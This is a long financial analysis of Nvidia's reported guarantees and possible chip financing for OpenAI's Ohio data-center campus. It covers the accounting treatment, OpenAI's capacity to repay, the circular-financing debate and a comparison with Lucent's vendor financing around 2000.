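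Nvidia would also have to estimate how much of the loan it might not collect and record that as an expense. If OpenAI defaulted later, Nvidia would normally record a credit loss and leave the original revenue unchanged.

A lease can count as a sale, called a sales-type lease, if it gives the customer most of the value of the chips. This applies if, for example, ownership passes to OpenAI at the end, the lease covers most of the chips' useful life, or the rent is worth nearly as much as the chips. Companies often set the last two thresholds at 75 percent of the useful life and 90 percent of the value. Under a sales-type lease, Nvidia would record most or all of the price as revenue at the start if it expected to collect the rent.

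Other leases from Nvidia would usually be operating leases. Nvidia would keep the chips on its books, depreciate them each year, and count the rent as revenue only as it earned it.

The estimate of how long chips last therefore affects when Nvidia records revenue. A five-year lease covers 83 percent of a six-year life but only half of a ten-year life. If Nvidia used its own optimistic estimate of chip life, it would have a harder time treating the lease as a sale on that test, though the lease could still qualify if the rent were high enough.

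If an outside lender paid for the chips, Nvidia could record the sale and receive the cash on delivery. If Nvidia guaranteed the loan, it would record part of the price, equal to the guarantee's fair value, as a liability. A promise to buy the chips back could have a larger effect, because Nvidia may have to account for the deal as a lease or a loan instead of a sale.

Nvidia could count a chip sale to a special-purpose vehicle as revenue only if the vehicle were separate from Nvidia for accounting purposes. Nvidia would have to include the vehicle in its own accounts if it both controlled the decisions that most affected the vehicle's results and bore a significant share of its possible losses. Sales to the vehicle would then be internal transfers, which produce no revenue. Nvidia's offer to support up to 25 percent of a deal would not be enough to cause this on its own, because Nvidia would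 also need control over those decisions.

### The same chips under different contracts

In this hypothetical example, in which all the terms are invented, Nvidia delivers $10 billion worth of chips at the start of the year. Under a five-year loan or lease at 8 percent interest, OpenAI pays about $2.5 billion at the end of each year, or $12.5 billion in total. The operating lease has the same annual rent but lasts only three years, and the chips have a useful life of six years. The guarantee has a fair value of $0.5 billion.

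| Arrangement | Nvidia's revenue in year one | Cash Nvidia receives by the end of year one |
|---|---|---|
| Outside loan, without Nvidia's support | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Outside loan that Nvidia guarantees | $9.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Five-year loan from Nvidia | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Five-year lease that counts as a sale | About $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Three-year operating lease | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
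| Five-year loan that fails the collectability test | None | $2.5 billion |

If Nvidia made the loan itself, it would report the same revenue as if an outside lender made it without Nvidia's support, but it would have $7.5 billion less cash at the end of the first year. Investors would see the difference in the cash flow statement and in the amount customers owed Nvidia, but not in sales growth.

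An operating lease would reduce reported sales the most among the arrangements that pass the collectability test. If Nvidia delivered $117 billion worth of chips to Ohio in one year, it would record about $29 billion of rent from them over the following 12 months. Nvidia would still own the chips when the leases ended, and could lease them again or sell them.

Nvidia also records revenue before it receives the cash, on a smaller scale, when it gives some investment-grade customers longer to pay. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports $63.1 billion in unpaid customer bills and an average collection time of 60 days, up from 45 the quarter before. Revenue rose 18 percent that quarter, while cash from operations fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion, partly because of these unpaid bills and partly because of taxes.

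Nvidia also has to pay its suppliers while it waits to be paid. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In the July schedule, almost all of the money was due by the end of fiscal 2029, when the first Ohio buildings should open. If Nvidia provided the loan or lease itself, it would pay for much of the equipment before OpenAI did.

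### How much would OpenAI have to pay for Nvidia to recover its costs?

At a gross margin of 75 percent, chips priced at $350 billion would cost Nvidia about $87.5 billion to supply. If Nvidia lent OpenAI the full price and OpenAI repaid $70 billion of principal a year, Nvidia would recover that cost with the second payment. It could then lose the remaining $210 billion and still have received more than it spent supplying the chips.

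The margin has since started to fall, mainly because memory chips have become much more expensive. In August Kress expected it to reach its lowest point, 71 to 72 percent, in the quarter ending in January 2027, and to be 72 to 73 percent for fiscal 2028, when price increases take effect. In November Nvidia kept the 71 to 72 percent range in its outlook.

| Gross margin | Cost of supplying $350 billion of chips | Share of the price that covers the cost |
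|---|---|---|
| 75 percent (the example) | $87.5 billion | 25 percent |
| 74.8 percent (quarter to October 2026) | $88.2 billion | 25.2 percent |
| 72 to 73 percent (August forecast for fiscal 2028) | $94.5 billion to $98 billion | 27 to 28 percent |
| 71 to 72 percent (outlook for the quarter to January 2027) | $98 billion to $101.5 billion | 28 to 29 percent |

The lower margin adds at most $14 billion to the cost, so the basic result hardly changes. But the margins are company-wide averages, and Nvidia has not published one for the Ohio equipment. The chips will also come from later generations, with different costs and prices.

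The example leaves out research, salaries and other operating expenses, which were about 8 percent of revenue in the latest quarter. A proportional share for Ohio would be $28 billion, which would raise the break-even point from 25 percent of the price to about 33 percent, though Nvidia would have most of these expenses even without the Ohio order. Nvidia might also owe tax on its profit before collecting the money. At a 16 percent rate, tax on the full gross profit would be about $42 billion, some of which Nvidia could recover later if OpenAI defaulted.

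The largest omission is what Nvidia could have earned by selling the chips to someone else. If another customer would have paid the full $350 billion in cash, and OpenAI defaults after paying only $87.5 billion, Nvidia covers its production costs but ends up $262.5 billion worse off than if it had sold to the other customer, less whatever it gets for the used chips. The 25 percent break-even point therefore measures the risk well only if Nvidia has spare capacity and no other buyer. When supply is as short as it was in 2026, the break-even point makes the financing look much safer than it would be.

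If outside lenders provide the money, the calculation applies only to whatever support Nvidia promised them.

### What does Nvidia gain from exclusivity?

Burke sees the August guarantee as a way to buy exclusivity and argues that the credit market now partly determines which chips OpenAI uses. OpenAI had spent the previous year ordering chips from other suppliers, and the Ohio campus was the largest it had announced.

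The table gives OpenAI's commitments as Burke and Nvidia described them in August 2026.

| Supplier | Size of OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 12 gigawatts, or 16 if Nvidia extends the Ohio arrangement |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts |
| Broadcom, making custom chips designed with OpenAI | Roughly 10 gigawatts |

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares as part of their deal. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price, so OpenAI gains if AMD's shares rise. Burke points out that, unlike Nvidia's guarantee, the warrants do little to help OpenAI finance a site.

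AMD and Broadcom together have commitments for about 16 gigawatts, as much as Nvidia would have with the whole Ohio campus. These figures come from separate announcements, which may measure gigawatts differently and may not be equally binding. They still show that OpenAI has serious alternatives to Nvidia. OpenAI has also described its own chip, Jalapeño, as better than Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Vivek Arya, the Bank of America analyst who raised the comparison on the August call.

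Huang replied that many custom chips only run finished AI models for a single service, while Nvidia's systems can also train models and work in any cloud. That is an advantage for a company that wants to move equipment between tasks, but OpenAI might be content with a cheaper, narrower chip for the work it does most. Exclusivity protects Nvidia's sales in the Ohio buildings even if a competitor's chip is better value for that work.

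The financing doesn't protect Nvidia from competition at other sites, where OpenAI can still install AMD and Broadcom chips. Nothing in the Ohio deal cancels those orders, but the two competitors would have difficulty finding enough power. Huang said that customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years in advance, so losing access to 8 gigawatts in Ohio could delay AMD's and Broadcom's sales.

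The protection is also less certain for the second half of the campus. Burke describes all 8 gigawatts as exclusive for the life of the lease, and Nvidia's August announcement also describes the campus as a whole. But Nvidia counts the remaining 3.75 gigawatts toward OpenAI's total only if Nvidia extends the arrangement, and the exclusivity clause in the published contract is part of the guarantee for each building. If exclusivity depends on that extension, competitors could still supply one set of chips, worth $132 billion to $176 billion, until Nvidia used its option.

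Before Nvidia disclosed the $105 billion cap, Burke estimated that it was guaranteeing $42 billion to $85 billion and that one generation of chips would bring in two to five times that amount. With the actual cap, the first generation's revenue would be 1.4 to 1.9 times the guarantee. Gross profit, a better comparison, would be $113 billion to $150 billion at a 75 percent margin, or 1.1 to 1.4 times the cap. The deal still looks favorable to Nvidia, because it would pay the full cap only in a very severe default. Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantee as of Oct. 25 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, 2026).

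Other chipmakers could also use their credit to win orders. Broadcom has already backed most of the debt in a $35 billion chip deal, and Burke suggests watching whether AMD offers OpenAI a guarantee of its own. But Nvidia is probably the only chipmaker that could do this for a campus of this size.

### How much could the upgrades add?

Exclusivity could bring Nvidia far more revenue from later chips than from the first set. If OpenAI equipped the first 4.25 gigawatts three times in 20 years, Nvidia would take in $450 billion to $600 billion at its current estimate per generation. Burke expects the site to outlast five or more generations. Five complete sets would bring in $750 billion to $1 trillion for the first 4.25 gigawatts, or $1.4 trillion to $1.9 trillion for all 8 gigawatts.

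These totals assume that OpenAI replaces every chip each time and that Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt stays the same. That figure more than doubled between Hopper and Vera Rubin, so later sets of chips could cost much more. It could also fall if competition at other sites forced Nvidia to cut its prices.

Nvidia plans a new product every year, but OpenAI would not need to buy each one. The published terms restrict whose hardware OpenAI may install, but the readable parts set no schedule for replacing it. OpenAI could keep its old chips longer, or put new equipment at a site where AMD and Broadcom could compete for the order. This gives it some bargaining power over prices, despite the exclusivity.

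Because the power supply in Ohio is limited, OpenAI has a reason to replace chips early if new ones do much more work with the same electricity. Nvidia says Vera Rubin can process 30 times as much per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra, though the gain will vary with the task. Even a threefold gain could be enough to justify early replacement if OpenAI had customers for the extra computing.

The $350 billion in chip financing would help Nvidia make only the first of these sales. Later sales would depend on OpenAI's revenue or more borrowing, and a second set of chips in the early 2030s might cost more than the first.

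## Could OpenAI repay $350 billion of chip financing?

OpenAI could not repay $350 billion of chip financing from its current revenue. Over five years at 8 percent interest, the payments would be about $88 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Payments for the first phase alone would be far more manageable, at about $9 billion a year. To pay for the whole campus, OpenAI would probably have to increase its revenue by around 46 percent a year until 2033. That is slower than the growth OpenAI forecasts to 2030, but few companies have grown so fast for so long.

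### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

OpenAI is private and does not publish full accounts. In early December, it said that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The dollar figures below come from press reports based on unnamed sources, investor briefings and leaked documents.

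OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

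Annualized revenue, which scales up a recent period's sales to a full year, then stayed about the same for the two months to the end of November. That was about 20 percent below OpenAI's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini. At that pace, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion. This is close to the forecast of nearly $13 billion in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), so OpenAI's internal target was probably higher than that forecast.

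OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion, including stock compensation, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Documents seen by the Journal give an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. The adjusted loss in the second quarter was $1.50 per dollar of revenue, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI is therefore losing less per dollar of revenue but more in total.

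OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it had forecast $25 billion for 2026. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Fortune in early December that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash and OpenAI raises no more, about $90 billion would remain at the end of 2027. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and expected to use it up as early as 2028, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. The first Ohio buildings are also due to open in 2028.

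In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and by early November it had completed the first $11 billion. By December it was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time, according to The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026).

**Credit and stock-market plans.** OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, according to Dina, citing the Financial Times. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, then postponed it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026 in September, and OpenAI is now aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A listing could considerably change OpenAI's financial position. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its listing in November,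 nearly three times the price of the chips for the first Ohio phase. But two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improved quickly.

### What the payments would be

The July reports gave no loan terms, so this illustrative calculation assumes that OpenAI borrows the full price of the chips and makes equal payments at the end of each year. The last column covers the first 800 megawatts, at roughly $44 billion per gigawatt.

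| Interest rate | Repayment period | Annual payment on $350 billion | Annual payment on the first $35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 5 years | $83 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 8 percent | 5 years | $88 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 10 percent | 5 years | $92 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 6 percent | 7 years | $63 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 8 percent | 7 years | $67 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 10 percent | 7 years | $72 billion | $7.2 billion |

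OpenAI's annual payments depend much more on the repayment period than on the interest rate. For a five-year loan at 8 percent, cutting the rate by two points would lower payments by less than $5 billion a year, while adding two years would lower them by about $20 billion a year. The longer loan would cost about $32 billion more in total interest, and OpenAI would still be paying for the chips in years six and seven, when it might want to replace them.

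Support from Nvidia could therefore help OpenAI more by persuading lenders to wait longer than by lowering the interest rate.

### What changes if the chips arrive in stages

OpenAI would buy chips as the buildings opened, so it would never owe the full $350 billion at once. In this example, it equips 0.8 gigawatts in 2028, 1.725 gigawatts a year in 2029 and 2030 to reach 4.25 gigawatts, and 1.875 gigawatts a year in 2031 and 2032 to reach 8 gigawatts. It finances each purchase with a separate five-year loan at 8 percent and starts payments the following year.

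The companies have not published the Ohio rent, so the table assumes $12.5 billion a year for the full campus, which is the $250 billion July lease guarantee spread over 20 years. It scales that rent to the capacity already open. The real rent could be higher or lower. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Chip payments | Assumed rent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 2030 | 27.7 | 3.9 | 32 |
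| 2031 | 46.6 | 6.6 | 53 |
| 2032 | 67.1 | 9.6 | 77 |
| 2033 | 87.7 | 12.5 | 100 |

With staged delivery, the debt would peak at about $241 billion at the end of 2032, because OpenAI would have repaid much of the early borrowing before the last chips arrived. The largest annual payment would still be $88 billion, but it wouldn't come until 2033, giving OpenAI about seven years to grow enough to afford it.

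After 2033 the payments would fall as each loan ended, but only if OpenAI kept using the old chips. If it replaced each set after five years at the same price, it would keep paying about $88 billion a year.

OpenAI could also buy fewer chips. If it stopped after the first 4.25 gigawatts, it would spend about $186 billion on chips, and the payments would peak at about $47 billion a year. The rent would be harder to reduce, because OpenAI has already signed leases for all 17 buildings and would have to find a subtenant or negotiate an exit. It would also still owe payments on any chips it had already received.

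Electricity would add to these costs. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 10-gigawatt campus all year would cost about $5 billion.

### OpenAI's other commitments

The Ohio data center is only part of OpenAI's planned spending on computing. In February, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion through 2030. A July presentation listed about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, though Stan cautions that this figure may include more kinds of spending. 杨 gives a total of about $750 billion for computing agreements through 2030.

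These totals overlap, and the $856 billion may already include the first Ohio chips. Under the schedule above, about $164 billion worth of the Ohio chips would arrive after 2030, outside the period the presentation covers.

The same presentation forecast total revenue of about $840 billion for the five years, slightly less than the computing bill alone. Yet OpenAI expected to burn only $278 billion, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. Stan explains that partners would finance much of the construction, so OpenAI would not pay for it all upfront.

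Chip financing works the same way. In the example, OpenAI would have received $186 billion of Ohio chips by the end of 2030 but paid only about $36 billion, including interest. A forecast that ends in 2030 therefore leaves out most of the loan payments.

### How fast would revenue have to grow?

OpenAI has forecast revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, $105 billion for 2027 and $350 billion for 2030. The reports do not give separate figures for 2028 and 2029, but subtracting the other years from the five-year total leaves about $350 billion for the two combined, or an average of $175 billion a year. This estimate is rough because the 2027 figure comes from a later forecast than the total.

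If OpenAI met those forecasts, the Ohio payments would look affordable at first. The $32 billion due in 2030 would be 9 percent of that year's revenue. If annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion instead, the payments would equal 20 percent of revenue in 2029, 63 percent in 2030, and more than 100 percent in 2031.

The next table shows the revenue OpenAI would need if it could spend only a given share of that revenue on chips and rent for the Ohio data center. Growth is the average annual rate from $35 billion in 2026.

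| Share of revenue spent on Ohio | Revenue needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2033 | Annual growth, 2026 to 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $316 billion | $1 trillion | 61 percent |
| 20 percent | $158 billion | $501 billion | 46 percent |
| 30 percent | $105 billion | $334 billion | 38 percent |

OpenAI could probably afford to spend close to 20 percent of its revenue on the Ohio data center, but not much more. Ohio would be about a quarter of the roughly 32 gigawatts OpenAI has planned with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. If the other sites cost as much per gigawatt, spending 20 percent of revenue on Ohio would mean spending 80 percent on computing overall, leaving 20 percent for salaries, research, marketing and taxes. OpenAI could spend a larger share on Ohio if the other sites used cheaper chips or were built more slowly.

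OpenAI's forecast implies that its revenue will grow about 77 percent a year from 2026 to 2030. If OpenAI meets that forecast, revenue would then have to grow only 13 percent a year to reach $501 billion in 2033. If it reaches only half its 2030 target, the Ohio payments would still take just 18 percent of revenue that year, but revenue would then have to grow about 42 percent a year to reach $501 billion in 2033.

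### Is that growth likely?

NVIDIA argues that the supply of computing limits the leading AI labs' growth more than customer demand does. If so, OpenAI could sell the extra computing from the Ohio chips as soon as it had it, and the revenue would help cover their cost. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in this argument, but OpenAI's results up to September fit it fairly well. Revenue nearly tripled in a year, and annualized revenue rose about 20 percent in July alone after new models came out, according to 鲍. OpenAI also raised its 2026 revenue forecast by about 16 percent.

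A shortage of computing explains the autumn results less well. The Journal partly blamed the flat revenue in October and November on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, which should not have slowed sales much if computing were the only limit. At the start of December, The Information also reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips, which suggests that computing was becoming less scarce.

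Competition makes the forecast harder to meet. Anthropic reported about $17 billion of revenue for the third quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million. Part of the revenue gap between the two companies comes from accounting, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some sales made through its own partners. The difference in losses is harder to explain by accounting. Google's latest model has been gaining market share, according to Forlini, and Amazon released a well-received open model in early December.

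OpenAI has cut its prices, and Bloomberg credited the cuts with helping third-quarter sales. Lower prices can raise revenue if customers buy much more, but OpenAI's loan payments would not fall with its prices. If it halved its prices, it would have to sell twice as much to make the same payment. Newer chips and more efficient models could make that possible at little extra cost, but competitors could use the same improvements to cut their own prices.

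Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, but they make the 2027 forecast much harder to meet. If annualized revenue is still $50 billion at the end of December, OpenAI would need to grow about 11 percent every month in 2027 to take in $105 billion, and would finish the year at an annualized rate of about $175 billion. Lenders will be able to compare the forecast with actual results before OpenAI needs the first Ohio chips in 2028.

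## Does financing its own customer make Nvidia's demand less real?

Demand for Nvidia's chips would still be real if Nvidia financed OpenAI, because OpenAI would receive the chips and presumably use them. But Nvidia's sales would be a poorer measure of what customers want and can afford. Critics who call such deals circular financing have at least three worries, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. They worry that end users don't want enough computing, that OpenAI can't pay for it, and that losses would spread to lenders and suppliers.

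### The circularity objection

Sales normally show what customers are willing and able to pay. If a customer lacks the cash and no independent lender will help, the seller can still make the sale by lending it the money. The sale then depends partly on how much risk the seller will accept. A seller can raise its reported sales by lending to weaker customers, at least until the repayments fall due.

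Suppose a company's sales grow from $100 billion to $120 billion in a year. If $15 billion of the second year's sales go to customers who can buy only with the company's credit, sales to everyone else grow by 5 percent instead of 20. Anyone who expects 20 percent growth to continue assumes that the company will keep extending more credit.

The objection holds only if OpenAI couldn't buy the chips without Nvidia's help. If OpenAI could borrow elsewhere on worse terms, Nvidia's support would be closer to a discount. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls Nvidia's offer to support up to 25 percent of some deals "in a certain sense, a price cut", according to Roytburg's *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (2026). For example, lowering the interest rate on a five-year, $10 billion chip loan from 10 percent to 6 percent would save the borrower about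 $264 million a year. Those savings are worth about $1 billion on the day of purchase, so if Nvidia charged nothing for its support, the chips would in effect be about 10 percent cheaper. The demand would be real, but at a price lower than the one on the invoice.

Nvidia's credit seems to have been necessary for the Ohio buildings, since SB Energy agreed to the leases only if Nvidia signed the guarantees. It is less clear that OpenAI needs Nvidia's credit for the chips, since it has until 2028 to find other lenders for the first of them.

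Michael Burry responded to the July report with "around and around we go", according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). Burry has a short position in Nvidia, so he profits if its shares fall, but that doesn't make his criticism wrong. *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)* (Zitron, 2026) makes a similar point through satire, with an imaginary Huang telling a crowd that the AI labs are losing too much money to afford his chips. The worry is older than the Ohio project. In October 2025, *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) observed that almost every article about a possible AI bust mentioned circular deals.

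Hedgeye, an investment research firm, argues that demand becomes sensitive to credit conditions when purchases are financed. In Ohio, a higher interest rate would matter less than a refusal to lend. Without financing, OpenAI might order far fewer chips even if its own customers wanted as much computing as before.

### How investors reacted

On Monday, July 27, the first trading day after the Journal's story, Nvidia's shares were down 4.5 percent by late morning, Axios reported. The cost of insuring its bonds against default also jumped.

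By August 14, investors' concerns had reportedly led Nvidia to cut the proposed guarantee. Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) described the company's $500 billion program with Wall Street firms, announced on August 10, as a sign that Nvidia would finance only so much of the AI boom alone. It reported that Nvidia's shares also dipped on that news.

The smaller guarantee seems to have caused less alarm. The day after Nvidia signed it, Hong cited the July fall as evidence of market concern and mentioned no new fall. But investors had known for three days that the guarantee would be less than $120 billion, so they could have felt much of any relief before the signing.

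Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion, so the 4.5 percent fall in July erased about $225 billion of its market value. In the hypothetical default described earlier, Nvidia lost $120 billion on the buildings and chips together. Even a one-in-five chance of that default would mean an expected loss of only $24 billion. Investors were therefore probably worried about more than the direct cost of a default. They may have concluded that Nvidia's future sales depended more on its own credit than they had thought.

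The fall doesn't prove that they were right, or even that this was their reason. The Journal reported the lease guarantee and the chip financing together, so nobody can tell how much of the fall either one caused. On the same day, Nvidia also announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's AI company.

Default insurance is a more direct, though still imperfect, measure of Nvidia's ability to pay its debts. On the usual assumption that bondholders would recover 40 percent after a default, the August 10 peak of 77.2 basis points implies about a 1.3 percent chance of default per year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Some buyers may also have wanted protection against a general fall in AI investments. Neither market measures how much computing end users want.

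### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia's first reason for denying that the Ohio deal is circular is that OpenAI pays the lease. That is true under the contract, since Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults. But in the third quarter, revenue from customers covered only about 43 percent of OpenAI's costs. Investors, including Nvidia with its $30 billion stake, have to cover the rest.

This could change before OpenAI owes its first rent in 2028. If payments from OpenAI's customers cover the rent by then, Nvidia's answer will hold for the buildings. Those payments still would not show that OpenAI could have signed the leases without Nvidia, and they would not settle who will finance the chips.

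Nvidia also compares securing the site to securing scarce supplies for its products, which it does when it foresees customer demand. The comparison explains why Nvidia would want the site early, but the customer in Ohio is OpenAI, and the critics doubt OpenAI's ability to pay.

**Outside investors will judge the deals.** Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said Nvidia's August program eased concerns about circular financing because others would provide most of the capital, Roytburg reported. Vivek Arya of Bank of America mostly agreed. An outside lender that risks its own money has a strong reason to check whether OpenAI can repay it. If several lenders refused, Nvidia would have a warning that its own sales team might prefer to ignore.

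The value of the lenders' judgment depends on how much they could lose. If Nvidia covered the first 25 percent of losses, a lender could be wrong about OpenAI and still get all its money back. The firms arranging the deals may also have little at stake. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, generally requires a company that packages loans into securities to keep part of the risk. But according to Hong, the staff of the US securities regulator concluded in July that certain data-center debt falls outside that rule. An arranger could then collect its fees and sell all the debt to an insurer or pension fund.

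The final buyers would still have reason to be careful, although they might have less information than the arranger. Thompson is uneasy about insurers and pension funds being involved because they are supposed to seek safe investments. Outside money would make Nvidia's sales better evidence of demand only if the investors could refuse bad deals and would lose money by accepting them.

Nvidia argues that other tenants could use the site and chips because its CUDA software lets many kinds of customers use the same equipment. Arya made a similar argument and added that CUDA can extend the chips' useful lives. If other companies would pay full price, the demand would be real even if OpenAI turned out to be a bad customer.

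This is Nvidia's most relevant reply to doubts about end users, but it has not been tested in a market with too much computing capacity. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters in July that "we will remain in this compute shortage no matter what". If that is right, Nvidia could easily replace OpenAI. But Axios warned that if Nvidia helps finance more capacity than the market can absorb, it could face lower chip prices, slower orders and losses on its guarantees all at once. In that case, the extra capacity it financed would also make a replacement tenant harder to find.

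### What happened to Lucent and Nortel

Lucent and Nortel were the largest North American makers of telephone network equipment in the late 1990s. Many new telephone and internet companies wanted to build networks but had little revenue, so both manufacturers lent them money to buy equipment.

By September 2000 Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to 24 percent of its annual sales. About $2 billion was outstanding. Nortel's commitments were about $3.1 billion, or roughly 10 percent of sales, with about $1.4 billion outstanding.

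Lucent's best-known borrower was Winstar, which used rooftop antennas to connect office buildings. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million. Courts later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it so that Lucent could report more revenue. An appeals court upheld an order for Lucent's successor to return a payment of about $188 million, plus interest.

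Lucent's lending to Winstar is the clearest example of vendor financing that made demand less real. Winstar did order the equipment, and it existed, but the orders reflected Lucent's sales targets more than Winstar's needs. Nothing comparable has emerged about OpenAI. It would be a warning sign if Nvidia delivered large numbers of chips to the Ohio site long before the buildings had power.

Dozens of other new telephone companies failed between 2000 and 2003. Lucent set aside more than $2 billion in fiscal 2001 for customers' unpaid bills and loans, and lost about $16 billion that year. It later cut most of its workforce and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Nortel lost about $27 billion in 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in 2009.

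Bad loans caused only part of the damage. Orders collapsed, even from customers that had never borrowed, and both companies had bought other businesses at very high prices. Much of Nortel's 2001 loss came from writing down those acquisitions, and accounting scandals later hurt the company. The loans had also helped hide how weak some customers were, so the manufacturers expanded too much before sales fell.

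### Is Nvidia in a stronger position than Lucent?

The table compares Lucent's position in September 2000 with Nvidia's. The last column is hypothetical because Nvidia has not announced a chip loan. Nvidia's percentages use expected fiscal 2027 sales of $424 billion and the $62.6 billion of cash and marketable securities it held in January 2026.

| | Lucent | Nvidia, August guarantee only | Nvidia, with a $350 billion chip loan as well |
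|---|---|---|---|
| Credit promised | $8.1 billion | $105 billion | $455 billion |
| Credit as a share of annual sales | 24 percent | 25 percent | 107 percent |
| Cash as a share of credit promised | 18 percent | 60 percent | 14 percent |
| Gross margin | About 40 percent | About 75 percent | About 75 percent |

Relative to sales, Nvidia's August guarantee alone is about as large as all the customer financing Lucent had promised, but Nvidia has much more cash to cover it. If Nvidia directly lent the full $350 billion reportedly under discussion for chips, it would have less cash per dollar of credit than Lucent had.

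The last column overstates the danger because the chips would arrive in stages. In the earlier example of this, OpenAI's chip debt peaked at $241 billion, about a third of the sales Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028. Nvidia also generates far more cash than Lucent did. Nvidia's operations produced $74.4 billion in the six months to July 2026, while Lucent's used up almost $300 million in fiscal 1999, even though it reported large profits that year.

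Nvidia's higher profit margins also help. At a 40 percent margin, Lucent had to collect 60 cents of each dollar of sales to recover its production costs. Nvidia needs about 25 cents, or up to 29 cents at the lower margins it expects. But a high margin protects Nvidia only against losing money on production. If sales fell as Lucent's did, Nvidia would lose future profits worth far more than the chips it had already delivered.

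Nvidia's risk in Ohio is more concentrated than Lucent's was because it depends on one customer, OpenAI. Lucent lent to many companies, although they all depended on the same telecom boom.

The telecom companies installed far more capacity than they could use. Common estimates in the early 2000s were that less than 5 percent of US long-distance fiber carried traffic. In *The Machine Must Be Fed*, Anderson (2026) recalls routers still in their boxes. Nvidia's chips have been in much heavier use, and the price of renting an H100 rose until at least June 2026. The reports of unsold servers and falling rents in early December are the first sign of a glut, but they are too recent to establish one.

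Fiber could sit unused for years until traffic grew, and later internet companies benefited from it. Idle chips would become outdated within a few years, so a shorter period of overbuilding could destroy more of their value.

The AI boom may also be larger than the telecom boom. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US output a year. Telecom investment averaged roughly 0.8 percent from 1996 to 2003. The Federal Reserve is more cautious, writing in its November financial stability report that the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom cycle, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*. The Fed also notes that strong cash flow reduced the largest cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until this year. Few of Lucent's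 borrowers had strong cash flow, and OpenAI doesn't have it either.

### Do end users want the computing?

The best evidence that demand for Nvidia's chips is real is the money spent on AI by people and businesses that receive no financing from Nvidia. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was nearly three times as high as a year earlier, and Anthropic's was about $17 billion. Nvidia's investments could not have produced most of that money.

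OpenAI's revenue alone could still exaggerate demand, because investors cover its losses and customers might buy much less if they had to pay the full cost. But part of OpenAI's spending goes to research on future models, so its losses don't show that it sells each answer below cost. Anthropic's results are more reassuring, since its customers covered about 97 percent of its costs in the quarter.

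End users therefore want a lot of computing at prices close to its full cost. It is much less certain that they will want enough to fill every planned site in the 2030s, or that they will buy it from OpenAI. OpenAI could lose its customers to Anthropic or Google and default on its chip financing while total demand for AI kept growing.

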